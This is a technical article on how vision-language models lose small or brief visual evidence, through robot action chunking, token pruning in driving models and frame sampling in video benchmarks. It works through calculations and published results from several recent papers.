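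Shorter chunks let a robot look more often, but that doesn't always help. In *What Makes a VLA Reactive?*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) had a real robot arm pick cubes from a conveyor belt. One version of π0.5 worked best when it replanned every 5 steps, and a version with more training worked best at 15. The second version barely moved at the start of each chunk, so when it replanned too soon, it saw almost the same scene and repeated the same slow start. With 10 steps per chunk, methods that stopped the arm to compute succeeded in 20% of trials, compared with 60 to 75% for methods that computed while it moved. Each setting had only 15 to 20 trials, so small differences mean little, but these gaps are large.

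In another test, the robot cut a chunk short whenever the model was uncertain about its next movements, but this never beat the best fixed chunk length. A model can be confident in its plan even when the object is about to move away, so its uncertainty is a poor guide to when it should look again.

A smaller model can monitor the scene during the chunk instead. In *Open-Loop Planning, Closed-Loop Verification* (2026), a light checking network compares new frames with the plan. When a robot failed to grasp a bowl, the checker discarded the remaining movements and called the large model to plan again. A robot that carried out all 64 planned movements without checking continued without the bowl. *VLA-Stem* (2026) uses a small safety network that receives the position and size of nearby obstacles at every control step and adjusts the large model's planned motion. The large model can then look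 less often, as long as another sensor or detector finds the obstacles in time.

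## How does a token budget erase small hazards, and can pruning keep them?

A pedestrian 1.7 metres tall and 0.5 metres wide stands in the road 60 metres ahead of a car. At 50 km/h, a driving model that samples at 1 FPS and takes one to two seconds to answer needs between 44 and 72 metres to stop, so it has to notice the pedestrian at about this distance. The car's camera records frames 1920 pixels wide across a 60-degree view. Half the frame's width divided by the tangent of half that angle gives the focal length in pixels:

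f = 960 / tan 30° ≈ 1,663

An object of height h at distance z is f · h / z pixels tall. That makes the pedestrian about 47 pixels tall and 14 wide.

Suppose the software shrinks the frame to 448 pixels across. The pedestrian now measures about 11 by 3 pixels and fills 18% of one 14-by-14 patch. If the model then merges each block of four patches into one token, the pedestrian fills less than 5% of that token, and the road and background fill the rest. The same calculation for the settings of current systems gives these figures:

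| How the frame reaches the model | Pedestrian's area, as a share of one token |
|---|---|
| Full HD, tokens of 32 by 32 pixels | 64% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus, two-minute clip | 19% |
| Gemini, 280 tokens per frame | 9% |
| 448 pixels across, four patches per token | 4.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus, one-hour video | 4% |
| Gemini, 70 tokens per frame | 2% |

Doubling the distance divides each share by four. A small share doesn't guarantee a miss, because a token can still encode a faint vertical streak. But at 11 by 3 pixels, even a person would struggle to tell a pedestrian from a post.

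Pruning can also delete the pedestrian's token altogether. A frame of 448 by 252 pixels gives 16 by 9, or 144, merged tokens. If the software keeps a random share r of them, an object that covers m tokens keeps at least one with a probability of about 1 − (1 − r)^m. At r = 10%, a lorry that covers 30 tokens keeps at least one about 96% of the time, but a pedestrian who fits inside a single token keeps it only 10% of the time. Pruning methods try to do better than random selection by choosing which tokens to keep.

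### What each kind of reduction loses

Resizing blurs the whole frame equally. Halving the width and height leaves a quarter of the tokens and a quarter of the pixels on every object. *Are We Using the Right Benchmark* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared resizing with four more elaborate methods on Qwen2-VL-7B. With 75% fewer tokens, resizing preserved 91.0% of the model's performance across eight benchmarks, and the best of the other four preserved 84.9%. Charts were an exception. With 89% fewer tokens, resizing reduced accuracy on chart questions from 81.6% to 24.8%, while VisionZip, which encodes the full-size image and then selects tokens, reduced it only to 48.4%. A distant pedestrian is probably more like a small label on a chart than the main subject of a photograph.

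Pooling also starts from a frame that the encoder has processed at its original size, then averages neighbouring tokens. If one of four neighbours shows the pedestrian and the others show asphalt, the pedestrian contributes a quarter of the average. Every part of the frame still contributes to the result, but small objects become fainter.

Pruning by attention score is more selective. Attention weights determine how strongly one token influences another. FastV, a widely used method, ranks visual tokens by the attention weight between each one and the last token of the prompt, then deletes the lowest-ranked. In *Feather the Throttle*, Endo, Wang and Yeung-Levy (2024) found that when FastV deleted 75% of the tokens after the model's third layer, the ones it kept lay on average 80.7% of the way down the image. This happened because the model's position encoding favours tokens close to the prompt,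 and the software lists image tokens row by row from the top, which puts the bottom row closest.

That bias is bad for a driving camera. If the camera points straight ahead from 1.5 metres above the road, a pedestrian 60 metres away appears between 49% and 54% of the way down the frame. The bottom of the frame shows the nearest stretch of road or the car's bonnet.

Better scoring removes much of this problem. Endo and colleagues took position out of the score, kept some evenly spaced tokens in an early round, and left the heaviest pruning to a later layer, where attention corresponded better to the object in question. These changes improved object localization more than fivefold over FastV. High scores can still cluster in one area, so *E2S-Pruner* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the image into a 4 by 4 grid and gives a small bonus to the best token in each cell. The bonus doesn't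 guarantee that every cell keeps a token.

Pruning by similarity keeps tokens that differ from one another and deletes near-duplicates. A token mostly filled by a pedestrian differs from the asphalt tokens around it and is likely to be kept, but if the pedestrian fills only 5% of the token and asphalt fills the rest, it may look like a duplicate of its neighbours. *Object-Centric Vision Token Pruning for Vision Language Models* (2025) describes failures of this kind in a related method that tries to keep one token per object, and attributes them to objects that are very small or have too little contrast with the background.

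In *TORINO* (2026), which groups tokens by visual concept, a model recognised a chair with about 242 and 150 tokens but missed it with 53. The paper describes this as inherent in any method that selects tokens by content and cuts their number very heavily, because larger regions outweigh small, isolated objects. Selecting tokens partly by their relevance to the question doesn't always help. *Representation Dynamics Reveal Semantic Saliency and Similarity for Visual Token Pruning* (2026) shows a kitchen photograph with bananas in a small area beneath the microwave. The model found them when it had all its tokens, but answered "none" when this kind of selection left it with 11.1%.

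Pruning can sometimes keep small objects. *VisionSelector* (2025), which trains a network to choose tokens, shows a tiny skier and some distant kites that kept their tokens even after the method removed 97.5% of the total. But skiers and kites usually appear against plain snow or sky. In visually complex scenes, which are more like a busy street, the same method missed some objects even with 10% of the tokens left.

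Merging combines similar tokens instead of deleting them. Qian and colleagues point out that methods such as ToMe do this without using the question as a guide, so they may combine regions that look alike but mean different things. Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of merging on InternVL3-38B in *Disagree to Prune*. When merging left 10% of the tokens, the model's score on yes-or-no questions about whether an object was present fell from 90.8 to 88.0, while its score for locating a described object fell from 94.6 to 26.9. The second drop matters for driving because a car needs to know where a pedestrian is.

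### Pruning for cars with several cameras

Driving models often take images from six cameras around the car. DriveMM, an open model that researchers commonly use for pruning tests, receives 729 tokens from each camera, or 4,374 for a single moment. Several recent methods are designed to reduce this number without retraining the model.

*Prune2Drive* (Xiong, Wen and colleagues, 2025) selects tokens by similarity. It starts with a random token, then repeatedly adds the remaining token that is least similar to its closest match among those already chosen. It stops when it reaches the camera's budget.

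A separate search sets the budgets. It tries different shares for the six cameras on 500 training examples, rewarding answers that resemble the reference text and penalising the number of tokens kept. The search takes three GPU hours, after which the shares stay fixed.

The paper's failure analysis shows that large objects can also lose most of their tokens. An orange bus and three white vehicles kept few because they filled large areas with uniform colour. Once the algorithm has chosen one token of orange paint, it gives the other orange tokens low priority because they closely match the first. The analysis shows which tokens were kept, but doesn't report whether the model then gave a wrong answer.

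Fixed per-camera budgets can also fail. *MVPruner* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows a case where Prune2Drive lost relevant information from the front-left camera. Most of the examples used to set its budgets were about the front and back views.

*ST-Prune* (Sha, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adds time to the selection. For each camera, it compares tokens from several consecutive frames and favours those that differ from the ones already chosen. It also gives each token a two-part score. The first part estimates motion from how far the token differs from the average at the same position over time. The second rises exponentially towards the newest frame. A second stage compares each token with its closest matches in the two neighbouring cameras and penalises the token if both cameras already cover it.

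These rules suit a vehicle that cuts across the view. They may help less with a pedestrian on a collision course, who stays in nearly the same place in the frame while slowly growing larger. If a child was visible two frames ago and is now behind a parked van, the preference for new frames also makes pruning more likely to discard the tokens that show the child, although the child's motion would count in favour of keeping them.

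MVPruner replaces the fixed camera budgets with ones that depend on the scene and the instruction. Before the language model's first layer, it gives more tokens to cameras with more varied content. Within each camera, it chooses tokens that are both relevant to the instruction and unlike those already chosen. Before layer 16, it prunes again, using attention between the instruction and each camera's tokens to set the budgets and choose which tokens to keep. Its "10%" retention rate is an average over all layers. In a 32-layer model, that works out to about 17% of the tokens in the first half of the layers and 3% in the second.

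All three papers report results with 25% and 10% of the tokens kept. The speed columns show how many times faster the model ran at 10%. Prefill is the stage in which the model processes the images and prompt before producing its first word.

| Method | Benchmark | All tokens | 25% kept | 10% kept | Prefill speed | Overall speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prune2Drive | DriveLM | 59.1 | 58.3 | 57.4 | 6.4× | 1.5× |
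| ST-Prune | DriveLM | 59.1 | 58.8 | 57.9 | – | – |
| MVPruner | DriveLM | 59.1 | 58.7 | 58.2 | 5.0× | 1.5× |
| Prune2Drive | DriveLMM-o1 | 74.2 | 69.3 | 68.3 | 2.6× | 1.4× |
| MVPruner | DriveLMM-o1 | 74.4 | 73.8 | 72.9 | 3.8× | 1.4× |
| ST-Prune | LingoQA | 70.8 | 68.2 | 65.2 | – | – |
| ST-Prune | NuInstruct | 28.4 | 29.1 | 27.8 | 3.0× | 2.8× |
| ST-Prune | OmniDrive | 64.4 | 64.7 | 64.5 | 2.5× | 2.0× |
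| MVPruner | MAPLM | 72.2 | 70.3 | 68.3 | 4.0× | 2.7× |

The overall speeds for Prune2Drive come from Yang and colleagues' own runs. In their tests, Prune2Drive scored 70.3 on DriveLMM-o1 with 10% of the tokens, somewhat better than in the original paper.

The reported speed gains from pruning are mostly in prefill. Pruning barely speeds up generating the answer, which takes most of the time when the answer is long. On DriveLM, MVPruner cut prefill from 1.97 to 0.40 seconds, but the total time for a complete answer only fell from 8.1 to about 5.6 seconds. At 50 km/h, a car covers 78 metres in 5.6 seconds. A model that outputs a short steering or braking command would benefit more from pruning.

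### Do average scores reveal lost hazards?

If 1% of a benchmark's questions concerned small hazards, and pruning made the model get all of those wrong but changed no other answers, the average score would fall by at most one point. When keeping 10% of the tokens, MVPruner lost 0.9 points on DriveLM and Prune2Drive lost 1.7. Drops of that size could reflect a slight decline everywhere or the complete loss of a rare kind of hazard.

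DriveLM's average is a particularly coarse measure. ChatGPT's rating of how closely each answer matches the reference makes up 40% of it, and similarity of wording, accuracy and the position of objects make up 20% each. Xiong and colleagues inadvertently showed how forgiving the average is when they checked their method by reversing its selection rule, so that it chose the most similar token at each step and filled the budget with near-duplicates. With 10% of the tokens, the model still scored 52.3, or 88% of its score with all of them.

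The damage from pruning is obvious on NuInstruct, which reports object detection separately. Sha and colleagues tested three general-purpose pruning methods that were not designed for driving. With all tokens, the model's detection score, which measures how well it finds and locates objects, was 22.3. With a quarter of the tokens, it fell to 1.9 under VisPruner and to zero under DivPrune and PACT. But DivPrune's score for describing scenes in words rose from 24.7 to 33.2. On OmniDrive, which scores only the wording of answers, DivPrune kept 97% of the original score, so a developer who looked only at OmniDrive would miss the loss in detection.

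ST-Prune scored 24.3 for detection with the same number of tokens, slightly more than the full model, and 19.7 with 10%. The choice of tokens explains only part of its advantage. ST-Prune deletes tokens inside the language model, after they have had a chance to exchange information, whereas DivPrune deletes them just before the language model. Moving ST-Prune to that earlier point lowered its NuInstruct average from 29.1 to 23.6, almost the same as DivPrune's 23.4.

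In one of the paper's examples, a vehicle is approaching from behind and to the right, and the model is asked about risks. With VisPruner or DivPrune, it answered that there were none. With PACT, it placed the risk in the front camera and drew a box around the whole frame. It named the correct camera and drew roughly the right box only with ST-Prune. DivPrune had kept some tokens near the vehicle, so it had reduced the evidence without removing all of it.

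The box around the vehicle that Sha and colleagues call small fills 23% of the camera's frame, according to the coordinates they give. The pedestrian at 60 metres fills 0.03% of the frame.

None of the three driving papers breaks down its main results by object size or distance, so a buyer can't tell from their scores whether a pruned model would notice that pedestrian. Xiong and colleagues and Sha and colleagues also acknowledge that they didn't test their methods in closed-loop driving, where the model's decisions affect what the cameras record next. *Planning-aligned Token Compression for Long-Context Autonomous Driving* (2026) includes a closed-loop test of a method that compresses 6,400 tokens to 1,424, but the test covers driving in general, not small hazards specifically.

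General image benchmarks have the same weakness. *Can Visual Input Be Compressed?* (2025) found that deleting two thirds of the tokens at random lowered LLaVA-1.5's average score only from 53.2 to 52.3, but its score for reading text fell by 17.9%. Endo and colleagues found that when FastV removed 75% of the tokens, scores on seven tasks fell by less than 8%, despite FastV's bias towards the bottom of the image. On four tests of locating objects, scores fell by 86 to 91%. The researchers concluded that many benchmarks don't require detailed vision.

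As a remedy, Liao and colleagues propose separating the easy questions, which a model can still answer from a shrunken image, from the hard ones, which it can't. With 75% fewer tokens, accuracy with the four methods they tested was 85 to 87% on the easy questions and 50 to 54% on the hard ones. The easy questions had raised the average without testing whether the methods preserved detail. Stricter scoring also helps. MAPLM, a benchmark about roads and lanes, measures both the share of questions answered correctly and the share of frames with no wrong answers. When Yang and colleagues applied FastV at 10%, the share of correct answers fell from 85.9% to 76.2%, but the share of frames with no wrong answers fell from 58.6% to 33.1%.

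Protecting high-stakes cases can raise the overall error rate. In *Not All Visual Tokens Are Equally Safe to Remove*, Wen, He and colleagues (2026) divided questions about documents into high and low stakes by keyword, so a question about an amount or a date counted as high. Giving every image 304 tokens produced errors on 30.0% of high-stakes and 37.3% of low-stakes questions. They then gave 512 tokens to the high-stakes questions and 96 to the others, which kept the total number of tokens the same. High-stakes errors fell to 13.3%, low-stakes errors rose to 84.3%, and the overall error rate rose from 33.7% to 48.8%.

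A method that allocated tokens by image content did no better than equal shares, because both kinds of question used the same kind of document and only the question showed what was at stake. A driver-assistance system gets no question that mentions a pedestrian, so its designer would have to decide in advance which cameras or parts of the frame should get more tokens. The strip around the horizon, where distant road users appear, is an obvious candidate.

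### Looking again at higher resolution

If the system still has the original frame, it can recover detail by cropping. Suppose it cuts out a region a quarter of the frame's width and a quarter of its height, and sends that to the model at 448 pixels across. The pedestrian in the crop measures 44 by 13 pixels and covers 73% of a token's area, sixteen times as much as before. The crop adds 144 tokens. Covering the whole frame this way takes sixteen crops and 2,304 tokens, about as many as sending the frame at full resolution, so cropping saves tokens only if the system can pick out the right region.

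Some methods let the model choose where to zoom in. But a model given only the shrunken frame has to base that choice on a token that is 95% road. If nothing in that token suggests a hazard, the model has no basis for zooming in there.

Pruning creates the same difficulty, and Li and colleagues prove a version of it. If two images differ only in the part that pruning removes, any warning signal calculated from the remaining tokens, including the model's own confidence, must be identical for both. If pruning changed the answer for one image but not the other, the signal is wrong about one of them.

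Their method, PRUDENT, avoids this by adding a small model that processes the full image. The large model first answers every question with half the usual number of tokens, and the small model answers the same questions with all the image's tokens. Where the two disagree, the large model may answer again with twice the usual number. If K is the usual budget and a quarter of the questions are answered again, the large model uses an average of K/2 + (1/4) · 2K = K tokens per question, the same as answering every question once with the usual budget.

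PRUDENT's advantage over other pruning methods is largest when few tokens are kept and the answer depends on a small detail. With an average of 2.5% of the tokens, InternVL3-38B answered 71.9% of chart questions correctly using PRUDENT, compared with 60.9% using the best of eight other pruning methods and 88.9% with all tokens. On locating described objects, it scored 72.6 with PRUDENT, 68.9 with the best alternative and 94.6 with all tokens. With 10% of the tokens, PRUDENT's lead in locating objects shrank to about two points.

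PRUDENT would be hard to use for hazard monitoring as it stands. The small model abstains when its answer is long, because two long answers rarely match word for word, so an open request such as "describe any dangers" would often get no second look. The small model also can't restore detail that the software discarded before either model received the image. If both models receive the frame at 448 pixels across, with a pedestrian 3 pixels wide, both may well answer that the road is clear.

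Radar or a conventional object detector running at full resolution could trigger a crop from outside the model and determine its location, but the system would then depend on that radar or detector to notice small hazards.

Another option is to send the sixteen crops in rotation, one with each frame, so the agent doesn't have to suspect a hazard before looking closely. But at 1 FPS, each part of the scene appears in detail only once every 16 seconds. A near-miss that lasts 0.6 seconds in one region has a 4% chance of appearing in a detailed crop.

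Cropping the image and asking the model again also takes time. If each answer takes a second, this adds at least another second, during which a car at 50 km/h moves about 14 metres closer to the pedestrian.

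## When a model misses a brief event, is sampling to blame?

Suppose an agent summarises an hour of warehouse video and leaves out a near-miss with a forklift. If no sampled frame showed the near-miss, the model never received the evidence, and the operator can fix that by sampling more often. If the frames did show it, the model failed to use the evidence, so the operator needs a better model, and extra frames would only add cost.

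Researchers can separate these causes by changing which frames a model receives and checking whether its answers improve. Liu and colleagues did this with questions about everyday videos, and Baskar and colleagues with simple animations.

### A thousand questions about brief events

Moment-Video, a benchmark by Liu and colleagues, has a separate video for each question, with a median length of eight seconds. Annotators picked a brief event in each video, then wrote a question that a viewer should be able to answer only by seeing that event. The videos show sport, daily life, computer screens, games, industrial work, animals, weather and AI-generated scenes.

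For 300 of the questions, the researchers marked the start and end of every event the answer depends on. Of these 609 events, 87.7% lasted one second or less, and the median length was 0.54 seconds. Half of the 300 questions depend on two or more events.

In one video, lightning strikes a tree, and the models were asked how the tree was damaged. Seed-2.0-Pro, a model from ByteDance, answered correctly. Gemini-3.1-Pro attributed the damage to a tornado, and GPT-5.4 attributed it to strong wind. Both answers fit a stormy scene without the lightning, so a user who hadn't watched the video would have no reason to doubt them.

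Most answers are free text, which another language model grades against a reference answer. This grader agreed with human raters about 97% of the time. On multiple-choice questions, a model has to pick the right answer under several orderings of the options, which makes lucky guesses rare.

Seed-2.0-Pro scored 39.6%, the highest of the 34 models tested. People scored 84.3% on a sample of 200 questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for each kind of question.

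| Question asks | Number of questions | People | Seed-2.0-Pro | Gemini-3.1-Pro, 1 FPS | Gemini-3.1-Pro, 5 FPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| whether or what change occurred | 135 | 81.1 | 50.4 | 32.6 | 42.2 |
| how many times | 472 | 82.4 | 31.1 | 19.7 | 30.1 |
| how an action unfolded | 308 | 88.3 | 47.1 | 33.4 | 48.1 |
| what followed from it | 85 | 83.3 | 42.4 | 34.1 | 42.4 |
| All | 1,000 | 84.3 | 39.6 | 26.9 | 38.3 |

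Seed-2.0-Pro's lead may come from sampling. It received each video through ByteDance's interface, whose frame count is undisclosed. When the researchers supplied frames at 1 FPS, with at most 64 per video, its score fell to 24.0%. But the smaller Seed-2.0-Lite scored 33.1% with the same kind of input, slightly more than through ByteDance's interface.

### More frames help some models

Raising the sampling rate from 1 to 5 FPS increased Gemini-3.1-Pro's score by 11.4 points, which closed about a fifth of the gap between it and humans. Raising the rate to 16 FPS did not improve the score further.

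| Model | 1 FPS | 5 FPS | 8 FPS | 16 FPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 26.9 | 38.3 | 36.3 | 36.6 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 26.9 | 36.2 | 37.0 | 34.9 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 22.8 | 26.4 | 25.6 | 27.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 24.1 | 24.8 | 25.3 | 25.7 |

The d/s formula explains why the gains level off. At 1 FPS, a 0.54-second event has a 54% chance of appearing in a frame. At 5 FPS, it appears in at least two frames. Higher rates mostly add more frames of events that are already in the model's input.

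The two Qwen models receive separate frames instead of a video file, and the researchers raised the frame limit along with the sampling rate, from 64 per video at 1 FPS to 128 at the higher rates. A 100-second video would therefore go from 64 frames to 128 when the nominal rate rose eightfold. Gemini takes the video file directly, so this limit didn't apply to it.

To remove the confound, Liu and colleagues compared 1 and 8 FPS on videos short enough to stay under the cap at both rates. The higher rate raised GPT-5.4's score from 17.1% to 31.8% on 299 questions. On 200 questions, it raised Qwen3.6-27B's score from 24.5% to 32.0% and Gemma-4-31B's from 19.0% to 25.0%. Qwen3.5-27B gained half a point, and InternVL3.5-30B lost 2.5 points, or five questions, which could easily be chance. So the frame rate itself matters, but much more for some models than for others.

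Other benchmarks also give mixed results. In *PerceptionComp* (2026), which tests detailed perception, GPT-o3 scored 34.0% with 16 frames and 43.5% with 50. *TempCloze* (2026) tests whether models can identify the missing middle of a video. Going from 8 to 20 frames per clip lowered every tested model's temporal alignment score. The paper suggests that many similar frames distract models from the few that matter.

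### Did the frames contain the answer?

A frame taken during an event doesn't always show what the question asks about. So for the 300 questions with timed events, Liu and colleagues had two reviewers inspect the frames each of five models received. The reviewers knew the question and the correct answer, and judged whether the frames contained sufficient, incomplete or no evidence.

At 1 FPS, the frames showed visible evidence of 41.7 to 44.3% of the events, depending on the model's frame cap. Because many questions require evidence of several events, only 65 to 69 of the 300 had sufficient evidence. At 8 FPS, the frames showed evidence of 90.0 to 97.4% of the events, and 253 to 291 questions had sufficient evidence.

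Yet the models still got most of those questions wrong. Where the reviewers judged the 8 FPS evidence sufficient, the four open-weight models answered 21.2 to 31.6% correctly and GPT-5.4 answered 35.6%. Multiplying out the published percentages gives the number of wrong answers behind these figures:

| Model | Wrong at 1 FPS | Of these, evidence incomplete or absent | Wrong at 8 FPS | Of these, evidence sufficient |
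|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 233 | 193 | 202 | 163 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 226 | 179 | 208 | 199 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 239 | 190 | 224 | 207 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 222 | 177 | 218 | 210 |
| InternVL3.5-30B | 234 | 186 | 238 | 219 |

Sampling is to blame for fewer of the errors at 1 FPS than the amount of missing evidence suggests. The evidence was incomplete or absent in about 80% of the errors, but when the researchers supplied nearly all the missing evidence, the number of errors fell by only 13% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Qwen3.6-27B, and rose slightly for InternVL. The models still failed most of the questions they had failed before.

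The audit probably overstates how usable the evidence was. Reviewers who know that a worker removed two plastic caps will look for the second one, and may accept a glimpse they would otherwise have overlooked. This bias can't explain most of the errors, though, since people who didn't know the answers still got 84% right when they watched the videos.

The audit is also limited because its reviewers looked at frames, whereas the language model receives tokens. The errors despite "sufficient" evidence therefore combine cases where token reduction lost the detail with cases where the language model received it but didn't use it. Liu and colleagues say their audit can't identify the stage at which the remaining errors arise.

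### Taking the event away

If models ignored brief events altogether, deleting the frames that show them wouldn't change the scores. Liu and colleagues tried this on the same 300 questions:

| Model | All sampled frames | Event frames removed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 30.7% | 15.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 25.3% | 14.7% |
| InternVL3.5-30B | 20.7% | 13.0% |

The models use event frames some of the time, but they kept at least half of their score without them, presumably by guessing and by using the rest of the scene. With no video at all, Qwen3.6-27B answered 8.0% of the full set of questions correctly. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that a model noticed the event.

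Shuffling the frames lowered scores less than removing the event did. Across all 1,000 questions, shuffling lowered scores by 7.9 points for Qwen3.6-27B, 5.2 for Gemma and 2.4 for InternVL. InternVL lost the least from shuffling and gained nothing from denser sampling. This may be because it makes little use of frame order, but three models provide only weak evidence.

The researchers also asked these models when the relevant events happened. They counted a predicted interval as correct if its overlap with the true interval was at least half of their combined span. The models found all the necessary events in at most 10% of the questions, even though about 97% of the events had at least one frame in the input. When they found all of them, they answered the question correctly 13 to 16 points more often. But those groups contain only 12 to 30 questions, and questions whose events are easier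 to find may also be easier to answer.

For 43 questions, the input contained every frame of the original video, so sampling had removed nothing. Gemma answered 13 of them correctly, Qwen3.6-27B answered 9, and InternVL answered 5.

### Bounces, blinks and changes of state

In real videos, brief events are often also small, blurred or partly hidden. Baskar and colleagues avoided these complications by generating 2,190 plain animations of bouncing balls, blinking objects and displays that switch from one lasting state to another. The model has to count the events. The researchers varied the number of events from 0 to 12 and their frequency from one every two seconds to four per second, with ten videos for each combination. The program that draws each video also logs the exact time of every event.

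Gemini 3.6 Flash's results for state changes at about 1 FPS look almost exactly as they would if sampling caused the errors. When the state changes at most once per second, every state lasts long enough to appear in a frame, and Gemini reliably counted up to 12 changes, where "reliably" means getting at least eight of ten videos right. At 1.5 changes per second, a state lasts 0.67 seconds and can fall between two frames. Gemini was then reliable only up to two changes, and at higher speeds usually only for a single change.

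The d/s reasoning from earlier also gives an accuracy ceiling for the task. A perfect counter that receives one frame per second and counts every difference between consecutive frames would go wrong only when a whole state falls between frames. It would get about 38% right over this mix of videos, and Gemini got 37.1%.

At 4 FPS, the same perfect counter would see every state and make no mistakes, but Gemini reached 40.7%. Sampling was enough to explain Gemini's errors at the lower rate, yet nearly all of them remained at 4 FPS. The 4 FPS test also supplied separate images instead of a video file, which may have made the task harder for Gemini.

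GPT-5.6 Sol came much closer to its ceiling. At 2 FPS, a perfect counter would get about 62% of these videos right, and GPT-5.6 Sol got 55.5 to 58.8%, depending on the prompt. Missing frames could therefore account for most of its errors on this task.

### Showing the model exactly the right frames

For bouncing balls, quadrupling the frame rate raised Gemini's accuracy from 19.6% to 29.3%. Accuracy reached 68.6% when Baskar and colleagues instead supplied three frames centred on each contact. With those frames, it was nearly perfect for up to five bounces, fell to 57% for eight, and was close to zero for ten or more. The researchers conclude that finding the events is a large part of the problem, but that models also lose track of long sequences even when they don't have to find the events themselves.

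The number of frame groups reveals the count, so the test can't show how much of the improvement came from seeing the contacts. The researchers also asked Gemini to list the time of each event and compared the list with the log. With frames centred on the contacts, Gemini's lists scored 9.7 out of 100 for agreement with the true times, and almost all its correct counts came with a list that didn't match the log. At 4 FPS, agreement was 3.7, compared with 36.6 for the original video. The higher counts at 4 FPS therefore don't show that Gemini recovered more of the actual bounces, although it may also be worse at assigning times to separate images than to a video.

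Event-centred frames helped GPT-5.6 Sol even more with blinks, raising its accuracy from 14.4% at 2 FPS to 76.4%. But they lowered accuracy on changes of state. Gemini's fell from 36.8% to 6.3%, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 8.5%.

Baskar and colleagues attribute this to the difference between a flash, which a single frame can show, and a lasting change of state. To count state changes, they argue, a model has to follow the state from one change to the next, and the event-centred frames leave out everything in between.

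This explanation doesn't fully account for their own results with smaller models. The same kind of frames raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score on changes of state from 26.6% to 69.4%, and InternVL3.5-8B's from 26.2% to 32.1%. Each group of frames shows the state just before and just after a change, which in principle is enough to count the changes. Qwen may have succeeded by counting groups of frames, while the larger models may have misread what the groups represented. Either way, removing frames between events can make a model miscount badly even when every event remains visible. A monitoring system that sends its model only moments of detected motion removes frames in a similar way.

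Different prompts didn't help with the bouncing balls. Gemini scored between 19.3% and 20.4% whether the researchers asked for a direct answer, a step-by-step list, a second check or longer reasoning. Longer reasoning made it list more than twice as many bounces as occurred.

### Where does the unused evidence go?

Slowing a video down is another way to test whether sampling is to blame. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Visual State Tracking in Multimodal Video Understanding*, used five-second animations of tasks such as following a rolling die. They repeated every frame five times, so that events as short as 0.2 seconds lasted at least a second and sampling at 1 FPS could no longer miss any. Gemini-3.1 Pro's score rose only from 51.4% to 53.6%. Always giving the most common answer would score 39.2%.

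Yu and colleagues then replaced three simple kinds of video with written descriptions of what happened at each step, and the models solved those tasks perfectly. They could work out the result of a series of die rolls but couldn't reliably extract each roll from the video. When the researchers examined Gemini's reasoning on failed questions, they found that more than half of the errors came from misidentifying an event, such as which two cups a person had swapped.

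Sampling may still cause some of the misses in the slowed videos, because the shortest events are guaranteed only one frame and a viewer may need two or three to see which way a die rolls. But if sampling were the main problem, five times as many distinct frames should have added more than 2.2 points.

Some models struggle to combine information across frames. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026) hid parts of each frame but left enough visible for a viewer to piece the scene together from several frames. People's performance barely dropped, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, fell to 8% on the paper's measure of success, even at 24 frames per second. Arranging the same partly hidden frames side by side in one image recovered most of the loss in every model tested, so the frames contained the information, but the models failed to combine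 it over time.

To see how far information from a video gets inside a model, researchers can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the answer from the model's internal numbers. *RepProbe* (2026) did this for counting repeated actions, using the numbers from which the model produces the first word of its answer. On synthetic videos with few repetitions, the probe for Qwen3-VL came within one of the right count 93.9% of the time, while the model's own answers did so 58.4% of the time. In the cases where only the probe came that close, the evidence had survived sampling and token reduction and reached the last step, but the model failed to turn it into the right answer.

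*Counting Events, Not Seeing Them* (Qian, 2026), a smaller study, found that models retain less of the evidence. It tested how well models count the times a red square crosses the screen. A probe could tell with 93% accuracy whether the square was visible in a two-second window. But a probe for the total number of crossings reached only 72%, barely more than the 67% achievable from clip length alone. The square left the screen for only 0.4 to 0.7 seconds between crossings. A reviewer looking at the frames could see every gap, but each token the model used to represent motion covered four seconds, too long to separate one crossing from the next.

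### What share belongs to sampling?

Each experiment improved the frames without changing the model, so the drop in errors shows how much an operator could gain from better sampling alone. This table gives the net percentage reduction in wrong answers, calculated from the published scores.

| Task | Model | Change to the frames | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moment-Video, all questions | Gemini-3.1-Pro | 1 to 5 FPS | 16% |
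| Moment-Video, 300 audited questions | GPT-5.4 | 1 to 8 FPS | 13% |
| Moment-Video, 300 audited questions | four open-weight models | 1 to 8 FPS | −2 to 8% |
| Rolling dice and similar animations | Gemini-3.1 Pro | video slowed fivefold | 5% |
| Ball bounces | Gemini 3.6 Flash | 1 to 4 FPS | 12% |
| Ball bounces | Gemini 3.6 Flash | frames centred on each contact | at most 61% |
| Blinks | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 FPS to frames centred on each blink | at most 72% |

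Denser uniform sampling removed at most about a sixth of the errors in any of these tests. The much larger gains came from choosing frames in a way that requires already knowing when the events happened. A method that picks frames by their content might recover part of that gain, but two such methods that Liu and colleagues tried did not consistently beat uniform sampling.

These percentages don't mean that the model is to blame for all the other errors, because some can be fixed only by improving both the sampling and the model. Suppose the frames contain the evidence for half of the questions, and the model answers 40% of questions correctly when it has the evidence and none when it doesn't. It gets 20% right overall. Perfect sampling alone would raise its score by 20 points, to 40%, and a perfect model with the same frames would raise it by 30 points, to 50%. Recovering the remaining 30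 of the 80 lost points requires both improvements.

This also means that the share of misses due to sampling should grow as models improve, because a model that makes good use of its frames loses more when one is missing. GPT-5.4 gained far more from denser sampling than the open-weight models did, and GPT-5.6 Sol came close to the limit that 2 FPS imposes on counting changes of state. Nobody appears to have published Moment-Video scores for Gemini 4 or GPT-6 Astra, so whether this trend continues is unknown. If it does, the default of one frame per second will handicap newer models more than these results suggest.

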